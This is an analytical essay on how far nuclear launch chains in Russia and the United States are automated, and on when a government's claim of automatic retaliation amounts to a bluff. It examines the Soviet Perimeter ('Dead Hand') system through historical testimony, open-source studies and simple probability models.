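# Claimed and actual automation in nuclear command, and the problem of bluffing

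## How a nuclear launch order works and which steps can be automated

A nuclear command system is the set of people, rules, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. In most public descriptions, people take the decisive steps: a leader gives an order, officers check it and crews carry it out. Some governments have nonetheless said, or let others believe, that their weapons would launch automatically if an attack killed the leaders. The best-known case is Perimeter, a Soviet and Russian backup system for sending launch orders, popularly called Dead Hand. There are similar claims about Russia's Poseidon torpedo and North Korea's nuclear law. How all of these actually work is secret, and a government that hopes to deter an attack may gain from exaggerating them.

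Whether such a claim is plausible depends on which steps of a launch order "automatic" refers to. There are roughly seven: detecting an attack, judging the warning, deciding, authorising the launch with codes, transmitting the order, firing, and guiding the weapon to its target. Machines have long done some of this work. In the 1950s, one of the first computer networks linked American warning systems to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). For several of the seven steps, a claim of automation would be true and unremarkable.

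The American nuclear command system is much better documented than the Russian one. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter, traces a Russian launch order step by step, but a note to it warns that there is almost no information on the subject. The chapter relies on a few unclassified reports from the 1990s, mainly a 1995 study by the American analyst Bruce Blair, which it describes as the most complete account in the open literature at the time. The description of the Russian system below is therefore a reconstruction, and much of it is only probable.

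### Warning and decision

An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch within minutes, and ground radars then track the missile. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (2025) that computers automatically generate an alert if the data cross preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls existing American early-warning technology "semi-automated", which seems fair because sensor data still pass through operators before reaching the command centres.

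A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction describes what those operators do. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it under freedom of information law, and Hayes (2026) goes through it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating events that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not, and notification means passing the result to command centres. According to the instruction, staff can adjust the rate of false reports but never bring it to zero. Commanders accept more false reports in return for speed when dealing with short-range missiles in a regional war, because flight times are very short. For an attack on North America they demand "unambiguous" warning, which Hayes thinks no real sensor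 network can deliver.

The same instruction required an operator in the regional warning network to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one action. Fully automating detection would remove that action too, and would change little else about the equipment.

Judging the warning is harder. The main American safeguard is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes it as a requirement for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. The real false-alarm rates are not public, but suppose each kind of sensor gave a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand, or about once every six weeks. If their errors were independent,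 both would err in the same hour about once in a million hours, which is more than a century. A common cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles both streams of data, would remove most of that advantage. This is one reason to keep people in the process who can ask whether an attack makes sense at that moment. According to Hayes, American officers held four times as many conferences to evaluate possible threats in the early 1980s as in the late 1970s. Only six of the events that prompted them went as far as a threat assessment conference.

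Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the Soviet satellite warning system was originally meant to have a visual channel, through which an operator would evaluate the situation alongside the automatic one. The designers later removed it, arguing that highly qualified professionals write and test the algorithm, while the operator on duty has less training and is subject to emotion. The system now moves from one threat level to the next automatically. The operator reports over a separate channel that a warning has gone out, and may argue that it is an error and should go no further. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that duty officers would normally have to confirm a satellite warning, but that a signal showing more than a certain number of attack indications might go directly to the highest level of command without confirmation.

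If these accounts are right, the warning step in Russia is already close to automatic. Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force and later worked on arms control, also insists that the process as a whole is impossible without people. Both can be true, because an automatic warning doesn't launch anything, and leaders then have a limited time to decide whether to do so.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. If warned of an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, who would describe the attack and offer options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). For this conference, machines calculate trajectories, likely impact points and the time left, and software lays out the options with their consequences. Saltini and colleagues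 state that none of these systems makes a launch decision, but they note that much of the system is classified and that they inferred parts of it from open literature.

Newer AI is being added to these same early steps. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to collecting and processing data and to supporting decisions, but that human judgement would remain final. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that this integration was under way without frameworks for managing its consequences.

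Fully automating the decision would require almost no additional technology. It takes only a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, send the order", which engineers could have built with 1960s electronics. The difficulty is getting reliable inputs, because the rule can be no better than the sensors that feed it, and no person remains to notice when they are wrong.

### Codes, transmission, firing and guidance

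Once a leader has ordered a launch, others must confirm that the order is genuine. In the United States this happens in a "decision conference", a term the Congressional Research Service takes from a 2021 memorandum by General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Milley wrote that the chairman is in the chain of communication but not in the chain of command. The advisers in the conference verify the president's identity and make sure the president is fully informed, but they cannot veto the order.

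Russia spreads the power to launch a little more widely. Ryabikhin reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal called Cheget, and that permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when a code arrives from at least two of the three. A preliminary command comes first, which connects the links of the system so that a launch order could pass through them later, but does not launch anything itself. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader can send the launch order and codes only after the early-warning system has produced a "missile attack" signal. A first strike would not be preceded by such a signal, so the leader and the defence minister would have to order the central command post to generate one manually.

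Machines already check codes at this step, but for automatic retaliation they would also have to store a valid code in advance and be able to release it, in case nobody is alive to enter one. A technical fault or an intruder could then, in principle, also release the code. Any government that claims to have a fully automatic system is implicitly claiming that it has accepted this risk.

Transmission is the step best suited to automation. Once a person has decided to launch, American software can compose an authenticated launch message very quickly, as Saltini and colleagues describe. The message then travels simultaneously by land lines, satellites, relay aircraft, and very-low-frequency radio for submerged submarines. After the crews have validated it, the process cannot be reversed, as The War Zone's *America’s Cold War Doomsday Satellite* notes. Russia has been shortening the transmission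 path, and Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that a new generation of its command system would carry orders directly to the missile launchers. Full automation would change this step only by having a sensor condition, rather than an officer, start the transmitter.

Firing normally involves a crew and keys, but both large nuclear powers have prepared to launch missiles even if the crews are dead. Officers in charge of American Minuteman III missiles must answer a prompt every six hours. If they don't, the launch equipment bypasses them and becomes ready to accept a valid code from outside. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that the equipment fires nothing without that code, and that another crew can answer the prompt in the meantime. Some readers had concluded that the United States had a dead hand of its own after *Air Force Magazine* reported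 that ten minutes of silence would set the missiles looking for a launch command from an aircraft. On the Soviet side, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that silo missiles could fire on a radioed order with no action by the regiment's duty officers. Both countries can therefore fire missiles without a crew, but a human may still have sent the order.

The last step, the weapon's flight to its target, has been automatic the longest. A ballistic missile steers itself once it has left the silo. The target may still have to be chosen. American missiles are aimed at open ocean by default, and crews would have to retarget them in a crisis. Ryabikhin says the new Russian command system can assign targets in flight to the newer missiles, the Topol-M, Yars and Bulava. A slower weapon that travels a long way under water, as Poseidon is meant to, needs far more autonomy.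 But a weapon's ability to find its own route doesn't show whether a person or a machine ordered the launch.

### The fear of decapitation

The chain can be broken near the top by a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. If it worked, a state could still have most of its missiles but nobody able to order their launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet decision-making was so centralised that losing the leadership and the central command post could have prevented any response. Americans had the same worry. The National Park Service's *The Airborne Command Post System* explains that during the Cold War the US Air Force kept a command post in the air at all times so that no attack on headquarters could stop presidential authority from reaching the forces.

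Flying command posts, bunkers and reserve headquarters are meant to let leaders ride out an attack, which means absorbing the first blow and finding out what happened before deciding how to respond. Waiting gives leaders time and near-certainty that the attack is real, since by then the evidence is explosions rather than radar tracks. Submarines at sea could still retaliate because they are very hard to find, and they form the core of the American ability to strike back. But it is uncertain whether anyone with the authority to order retaliation would be left with a working radio.

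States that doubt they would survive a nuclear attack have three standard options. One is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. The leaders are still alive to make the decision, but they have only a few minutes and must rely entirely on the warning system. Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever meant to fire on warning alone or would have waited for the first explosions on its soil.

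Predelegation gives lower commanders authority in advance to launch if stated conditions hold. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reconstructs a Soviet version with three strict conditions. The equipment had to confirm that there was no contact with the supreme commander. Detectors, apparently including seismic ones, had to record nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The supreme commander had to have given authority beforehand, probably at the same time as the preliminary command. Officers at a central or reserve command centre could then launch with their own codes.

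Automatic retaliation removes those officers as well. How little else it changes is easiest to see if one writes the two arrangements out as rules. Let:

- A = the leader gave authority in advance
- C = contact with the leader has failed
- E = detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory
- H = an officer at the command centre chooses to launch

Under Soviet-style predelegation, a launch occurs if A, C, E and H are all true. Under automatic retaliation, A, C and E are enough. The two systems can have identical sensors, radio links and advance authority, and H leaves hardly any trace in the hardware. This is a large part of why outsiders find it so hard to tell which one a country has.

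Dropping H matters a great deal for safety, though. Cortino and Murphy describe the basic requirement on American nuclear command as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and a weapon must never launch or explode by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because each check that could stop a false order could also block a real one if it fails or an enemy destroys it. An officer in a bunker might refuse, hesitate or be dead when a real order arrives, but might also prevent a mistaken launch by deciding to wait after seeing a seismic reading, a dead telephone line and no other sign of attack.

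Launch on warning also strains "never", because the human who still makes the decision has little time to think. Someone who fears a hurried leader more than a faulty sensor could even argue that automatic retaliation is safer, since a leader who knows that retaliation is certain is under less pressure to fire on a doubtful radar track. The argument is serious, but it works only if the automatic system waits for actual explosions and has very good detectors, and outsiders can't check either condition.

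### "Automated" and "automatic"

Much confusion about these systems comes from the words "automated" and "automatic". In automated mode, machines gather data and prepare the order, but a person must take the last step. In automatic mode, once someone has switched it on, the system sends the launch order when set conditions hold, with no further human act. Russian engineers use *avtomatizirovannyy* (automated) for systems in which people work with the help of computers, and *avtomaticheskiy* (automatic) for equipment that runs without people. The two words look and sound alike, and translators into English often render both as "automatic". Ryabikhin, writing in English, makes the meaning clear in one place by calling the main Russian command system "Automated (computer aided)". Without that clarification, English readers can mistake a computer-aided system for commanding a retaliatory strike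 for a machine that retaliates by itself.

English sources also blur the distinctions between steps, usually by using a word that fits one step to describe the whole chain. One example is the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a radio transmitter on top of a missile that the United States kept ready during the Cold War. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*, planning began in 1961 and a first test flight on a small rocket succeeded the next year. The system became operational in late 1967 on six Minuteman II missiles in Missouri, and by the mid-1980s there were up to twelve. Each carried two powerful transmitters in place of a warhead. Fired on a very high trajectory, it could send prerecorded attack orders for up to thirty minutes to every bomber and missile base within its line of sight. It was a backup in case an attack destroyed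 the command posts on the ground and in the air. The Air Force retired it in 1991, when secure satellites had made it unnecessary.

*ERCS System*, a fact sheet from Hill Air Force Base, which maintained missiles of this type, says that the transmitters would "automatically broadcast" their messages, and The War Zone has called the system essentially an automatic transmitter. Both descriptions are accurate, but a person had to decide to launch the rocket, as The War Zone also points out, and no sensor could make that decision. By the definitions above, the system was automated. Perimeter also uses a missile that broadcasts launch orders in flight, so the existence of such missiles does not show whether Perimeter is automatic.

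Even when "automatic" is the right word, it can mean three different things. It can mean that engineers have built an automatic mode, that the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis, or, in the strongest sense, that it is always on, even when there is no dispute. People often confuse these. A 1993 *New York Times* story, which The War Zone quotes, described Soviet officers sending a coded message to switch on the dead hand "in a crisis", but popular retellings tend to omit that condition and describe a machine that is permanently armed.

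The two kinds of automatic mode differ partly in how much control people have. A leader who switches on an automatic mode in a crisis has decided in advance to retaliate if certain conditions are met, and can presumably cancel that decision by switching the mode off. If the mode is always on, whoever approved the design made the decision, possibly decades ago.

Turning the mode on only in a crisis also reduces exposure to error. Suppose there is a small chance per day, q, that faulty equipment or bad luck satisfies all the launch conditions when there has been no attack. While q stays small, the chance of an accidental launch in a year is roughly q times the number of days the mode is on. Ten days of crisis a year would then carry about one thirty-sixth of the risk of leaving it on permanently. The true reduction is probably smaller, because q is likely to rise in a crisis, when communications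 fail more often, forces move about, and operators expect the worst. If a conventional war has already begun, explosions are shaking the ground near the detectors, and the line to the capital may be dead for reasons unrelated to a nuclear attack.

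## When a claim of automatic launch is a bluff

A bluff is a claim about one's forces or intentions that the speaker knows to be false and wants an adversary to believe. A government that claims its missiles would launch automatically may really have the sensors, radio links and stored codes it describes, and be hiding only that an officer would still have to choose to launch (condition H in the launch rule set out earlier).

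Scholars disagree about what bluffing is. Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, traces it from card games to the courtroom and argues that it differs from other deception because the target can defeat a bluff by calling it. That test is of little use here, because an adversary could call this bluff only by killing the leaders and waiting to see whether missiles were launched. Even then it might not learn the answer, since missiles launched by an officer in a bunker look exactly like missiles launched by a machine, and if none came, the attack might have destroyed the radio links. It makes more sense to define the bluff by what the speaker knows, whether or not anyone could ever call it.

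### Claims that resemble bluffs

An exaggeration overstates something real, as when a general says that a working automatic system would survive any attack. But an exaggeration can also contain a bluff. If a government has an automatic mode that its leaders would switch on only in a crisis, and it announces that the mode is always on, it is bluffing about readiness, though not about having the equipment. The safest procedure is to write the claim as one exact sentence and check whether it is false.

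The speaker may also believe the overstatement. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A minister who believed the hype would be mistaken rather than bluffing. This could be more dangerous than a bluff, because a bluffing government knows that it still needs its officers.

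A government is deliberately ambiguous when it refuses to say how its system works, or picks words that fit either reading. Philosophers dispute whether this counts as deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), one question is whether deceiving people requires trying to give them false beliefs, or whether keeping them from acquiring true ones is enough. On either view, ambiguity is not a bluff, because the government makes no false claim. Declining to deny a false rumour is also ambiguity, unless the government planted the rumour, in which case it is bluffing.

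When a translator renders a Russian engineer's "automated" as "automatic," the error exists only in the English version. But a government that deliberately uses the wrong word in its own English press release is responsible for the false claim.

Finally, a government may sincerely plan a system and never finish it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, notes that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. A government is bluffing if it claims to have an automatic system that exists only on paper, but not if it says it will build one and later cancels the project.

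### Claim and fact

Setting what a government claims against what it has gives four combinations.

| | The system is automatic | The system is not automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **The government claims it is** | True claim | Bluff, if the government knows |
| **The government makes no such claim** | Secret automatic system | Ordinary command system, perhaps with rumours |

A government with a true claim has trouble proving it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation is in software, so its effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis or war. They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver could win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A state that automates retaliation but can't prove it is like a driver who has torn out the wheel but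 is still holding it inside the car, where the other driver can't see that it is detached. An honest government and a bluffing one may therefore look the same from outside. The adversary also has a general reason to doubt such claims because, as Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war*, states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it.

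Armed forces do keep such systems secret, even from their own side, although a secret automatic system seems pointless as a deterrent, which the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* made into a joke. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) reprints a remark by Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when Perimeter was created, that he "was never told" about it. The remark shows that Perimeter was secret, but not that it was automatic. Horowitz notes that accounts still disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

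Outsiders may believe a system is automatic even when it is not and nobody has claimed that it is. The readers who decided that American Minuteman missiles amounted to a dead hand had misunderstood a magazine article, and no government had tried to mislead them. Widespread belief in an automatic system therefore does not prove that anyone bluffed.

### A rule of behaviour, and who knows it

Most bluffs about weapons concern how many there are or what they can do. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that nobody could stop his ballistic missiles. Time's *Russia Shooting Match* reported that he invited the Americans to "a peaceful rocket contest" if they doubted it. Such a contest was possible, because engineers can fire missiles at a test range. Satellites can also photograph silos.

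A claim of automatic launch describes how a system would behave in a situation that has never occurred. A test could show that a command missile like Perimeter's broadcasts its launch orders in flight and that the receivers respond, but not whether an officer would have to start the process in a real war. Even a successful demonstration of the automatic mode would not show whether that mode is normally switched on.

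A bluff about automatic launch also differs from the usual nuclear bluff in who knows the truth. In the usual case, a leader can bluff alone by privately resolving never to retaliate. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, argues that people lower in the chain of command must still sincerely intend to fire if ordered, because adversaries would soon discover an attempt to bluff at every level. Wharton (1962), in *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff*, had made a similar distinction between governments, which might not have decided what they would do, and the men standing by the bombers and missiles. Wharton thought it psychologically impossible to be ready to launch at a moment's notice without intending to.

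When a government falsely claims that its launch system is automatic, everyone in the chain of command may still sincerely intend to retaliate. The deception is only about one post, where an officer would have to make the decision that the government says a machine would make. Missile crews can't tell from a valid launch order whether a person or a machine sent it. Only the duty officers at the command centre, some engineers and a few superiors need to know the truth, and even the duty officers could be wrong if the designers had added a mode that bypasses them. Most of the state's officers could therefore repeat a false claim, or deny a true one, in good faith.

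### Capability and resolve

Capability is what a state is able to do, and resolve is its willingness to do it. Schelling observes that military planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities, whereas deterrence is about intentions. An attacker planning a decapitation strike has to ask both whether any missiles would survive and whether anyone left in charge would choose to fire them. If the system is automatic, the second question drops out. Let:

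- s = the chance that enough missiles and radio links survive to retaliate
- w = the chance that a surviving person with authority chooses to launch
- a = the chance that an automatic mode exists and is switched on

If these are the attacker's estimates, and the machine works whenever the links survive, the chance of retaliation is:

s × [a + (1 − a) × w]

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.8 and w = 0.5. An attacker who is sure that the system depends on people sets a at 0 and expects retaliation with a probability of 0.4. An attacker who fully believes the claim of automation sets a at 1 and expects retaliation with a probability of 0.8. The defenders' resolve is the same in both cases, but the second attacker's estimate no longer includes w and depends only on the equipment.

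A claim of automatic launch is a statement of present fact, while an ordinary threat is a forecast of what a government will do. Schelling calls a commitment "not so much a policy as a prediction", since governments can't work out in advance what they would do in every contingency. McMahan likewise separates a leader who is bluffing, and intends not to carry out a threat, from one who hasn't decided. An undecided leader has no settled intention for the threat to misrepresent. But a launch system's software either contains an automatic mode today or doesn't, so a false claim about it misstates a fact in a way that an ordinary threat often doesn't.

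Automatic retaliation still requires some resolve, but the leader needs it when switching the system on rather than after the bombs have fallen. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who ran survey experiments on automated nuclear threats, acknowledge in *Out of the Loop* that people would still have to design such a system, activate it and perhaps refrain from overriding it. They told respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the fictional Russian system was on. A real attacker would have no such assurance and would have to estimate *a* in two steps. If there were a 60 per cent chance that the mode existed, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader had dared to switch it on, *a* would be 0.3 and the probability of retaliation 0.52.

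### Hard cases

Suppose engineers have built an automatic mode and the leaders have privately decided never to use it. The leaders can truthfully say that they have an automatic system. But if they say "If you kill us, our missiles will launch by themselves," they are bluffing about their resolve, because they know the claim is false. If they merely haven't decided whether to switch the system on, the case is closer to McMahan's undecided leader, and "bluff" is too strong a word. Either way, an outsider should be careful about dismissing the threat, because a frightened successor could make it true with a single order.

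Standing orders are harder to classify. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 under which officers had to mobilise after an armed attack even if the government gave no order, and had to treat any order to stop as false. In an order of April 1940, Switzerland told every soldier that it would fight if attacked and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Either response could fairly be called automatic, even though people would carry out every step. A nuclear version would be predelegation. A government is bluffing if it calls such orders "automatic" so that foreigners will think a computer carries them out, but not if it uses the word among officers who understand the orders.

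Khrushchev met the American politician Averell Harriman on June 23, 1959, according to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1959). As Schelling retells Harriman's account, Khrushchev warned that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. He may have meant a machine, a standing order or simply "without hesitation". The last seems most likely to me, though only as a reading of the scene, since nothing in the exchange described a device. Schelling adds that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles then that could strike Washington, in which case he was bluffing about the weapons themselves.

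An official who doesn't know how the system works can also make the claim. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, holds that a lie requires an insincere statement, one that the speaker believes to be false or doesn't believe to be true. An official who says the system is automatic without any view on whether it is is therefore insincere, but he isn't bluffing, because a bluffer has to know that the claim is false. Whether the state is bluffing depends on what the people who decided to make the claim knew. If they knew it was false and gave the official a script, the state is bluffing through a messenger who may be honest, and therefore convincing. An official's sincerity is weak evidence in either direction. Kvitsinsky, for example, could have truthfully denied all knowledge of Perimeter while it was under construction.

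A false claim of automatic launch can become true later, and Schelling's discussion of the Cuban missile crisis suggests one way this might happen. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought it inconceivable that Kennedy had told senior officials not to treat this as policy. Even if it was pure rhetoric, they would probably have acted on it, so the announcement made such retaliation somewhat more likely. In the same way, officers might plan around a fictitious automatic system and engineers might get the money to build it, which would make the claim true once the system worked. A true claim can also become false if a government quietly dismantles a real system but keeps repeating the claim, so any judgment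 about whether such a claim is true needs to include a date.

### The intended audience

The obvious audience for such a claim is foreign leaders, who would decide whether to attack. A government could reach them privately, through diplomats or a deliberate leak. Public claims also reach foreign voters, who may react differently. In the experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the British public thought accidental nuclear use more likely when a threat relied on automation, but members of Parliament did not. If that holds more widely, sensational publicity about a doomsday machine is better suited to frightening voters than to persuading the people who advise on war.

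A claim of automatic launch may also be meant for a domestic audience. Horowitz and colleagues relay accounts from former Soviet officers that Perimeter was meant to influence Soviet leaders rather than American ones, by easing the pressure on Soviet leaders to fire on a doubtful warning. This would explain why the Soviet Union didn't advertise it. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control. Such a regime could have reason to tell its generals that their refusal would not stop a launch, whether or not that was true. The Norwegian and Swiss orders also seemed to Schelling to be mainly for internal discipline and morale.

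A false claim meant only for a state's own elite deceives them, but it is not a bluff, because it isn't intended to deceive an adversary. Foreign intelligence services may pick it up anyway, and they would probably trust a secret briefing to generals more than a public speech, even when the briefing is the false one.

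## Was the Soviet Perimeter system ever fully automatic?

Perimeter was probably never fully automatic, although it came close. Soviet engineers built a system that could carry a launch order to the missiles and fire them with almost no human help. The evidence that a machine could also have given the order is much weaker, and no Soviet witness says that anyone ever switched such a machine on. The witnesses contradict each other, partly because they use the name "Dead Hand" for different things.

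### How Perimeter worked

From the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, but some of its experts doubted that the order would get through. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports a calculation by Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the science and technology committee of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. He found that after a full-scale nuclear attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute estimated 10 per cent. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

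Part of the remedy was the command missile, which, like its American counterpart, broadcast launch orders in flight. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, told Hines that design work began in the mid-1960s. David Hoffman, a journalist whose 2009 book *The Dead Hand* includes a history of Perimeter, stressed a later cause in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). He said Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. If both men are right, the planned deployment made an existing project urgent.

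The Russian nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig gives the fullest public account of the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). In peacetime, he writes, the equipment physically cannot execute a launch order. If the early-warning system reports an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff connects the political and military leaders in a conference call. If they agree, they send the preliminary command, which opens the channels for a later launch order and authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order independently if certain conditions hold. Because the preliminary command launches nothing by itself, the threshold for sending it is not very high.

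Some reserve posts are aircraft and others are bunkers. The best protected bunkers, such as the one inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen, should survive a direct nuclear hit. The conditions for launch are those in the rule set out earlier. The leaders supply A by sending the preliminary command. Instruments establish C (lost contact, here with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post) and E (nuclear explosions). The dispute about Perimeter is over H, the officer's choice to launch.

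If the reserve post issues the order, radio can carry it to the command missiles. These missiles then fly over the country and transmit the order to the surviving silo missiles, which launch without their crews. Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Kataev said that the command missiles stood near the clusters of ordinary silos but outside them, and that each served a particular set of launchers. Their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he and his colleagues quoted for ordinary silos.

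Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only this relay, and Podvig stresses that it is one of many systems for delivering the launch command.

### The test of 13 November 1984

In the newspaper article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a Soviet exercise that had looked unremarkable at the time. American intelligence had tracked two long-range missiles fired forty minutes apart on 13 November 1984. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials corroborated key details.

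The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes, without which lower commanders normally cannot launch, and allowed the station to act on its own. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then left its silo and flew to the test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

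The timing is a little odd. Blair puts the communications rockets' flight time at thirty minutes, so if the SS-20 flew for that long, the SS-18 launched after it had come down. There may have been a built-in delay, but Blair doesn't mention one. The SS-20 was also a stand-in, since he says the operational rockets sat in SS-17 silos or on mobile SS-25 launchers.

The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but not that the decision to launch was automatic. American sensors could record the two launches but not what happened inside the radio station, and an officer pressing a button there would have produced the same two launches. Nobody had killed the Soviet leaders or exploded a nuclear weapon near the detectors, so someone must have simulated those conditions or bypassed them. Blair doesn't say whether the test used the detectors.

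For a real war, Blair describes something closer to a doomsday machine. Electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and the break in communications with the General Staff. The apparatus would then form a launch order, with codes, and transmit it through a buried antenna to rockets up to 600 miles away. But he also writes that "a small team" must be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest is "totally automated".

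Whether the system was automatic depends on what those procedures were. It was automatic if the team only kept the generators running, but automated if one of its members had to turn the key that released the order and could decline to. Blair's article leaves this open, though he later called the system "semi-automatic", which fits the second reading better. The day after the article appeared, The Independent reported that other specialists consulted thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

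### The officers in the bunker

Valery Yarynich, a Rocket Forces colonel who had worked on Perimeter, gave the team a much larger role. In his account, the final decision belonged to duty officers in a bunker. Even after they had received the preliminary command, lost contact with their superiors and seen their instruments detect nuclear explosions, they would still have had to choose to send the order. Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich, gives the same account and adds that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

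Yarynich worked on the system and is probably the best witness to what the duty officers had to do, but he could not have ruled out a mode that his superiors kept from him or that engineers added after he left the project. Hoffman's and Podvig's accounts are not fully independent of his. Hoffman relied on him, and Podvig cites his book for the conditions that the reserve post has to check. Podvig is more guarded than Yarynich and says that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the officers would have had.

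### What four Soviet officials told American interviewers

In the early 1990s BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed retired Soviet officials about Cold War strategy. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull published the interview records in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), and Hines also used them in his thesis. Four of the officials discussed an automatic trigger for the command missiles.

| Witness | Post | Record | On the automatic trigger |
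|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General in charge of the Rocket Forces' control systems | December 1992, from notes | In place, but off except in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on strategy | December 1992, from tape | An idea that the Soviet side rejected |
| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser in the party's defence-industry department | June 1993, from notes | One of two ways to fire the command missiles |
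| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the leading missile research institute | September 1993, from notes | Designed by his team, then rejected |

Korobushin made the boldest claim, that a system then in place would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every nuclear command centre and killed all the leaders. A combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. Taken literally, this rules out a role for Yarynich's officers, because their bunker was itself a command centre. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

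Few people were better placed to know than Korobushin. But he revealed the system while arguing that an American plan to target Soviet leaders would have been futile, and Hines recalls that he did so "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". The written summary also changes tense, describing the system as in place "right now" and then describing what "would have" triggered it. That could be a slip by Korobushin, the translator or the note-taker, and there was no tape to check.

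Kataev gave a more detailed account that seems to confirm Korobushin's, but the two are not independent witnesses, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part. BDM's interviewers tried to question people separately to avoid this problem, and admit that they sometimes couldn't. In Kataev's account, a leader would unblock a central safeguard, which would hand control to a local trigger attached to each command missile. Light, seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density from an incoming strike would then fire the missile.

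Kataev's dates have also caused confusion. When Hines asked him whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, Kataev replied that they were definitely operational by the early 1980s. That answer dates the command missiles, not the trigger. In the main text of the thesis, Hines cites Kataev and others for an automated launch system that became operational by the late 1970s, but two pages later he concludes that it is not clear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed and activated the trigger. Quoting only the earlier passage makes the evidence look much stronger than Hines thought it was.

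Kataev's job also limited what he could have known. He told the interviewers that his department handled the development and production of weapons and their transfer to the forces, but had no control over what the army then did with them. He might well have known that a factory had delivered a trigger, but he was less likely to know whether duty crews ever connected it.

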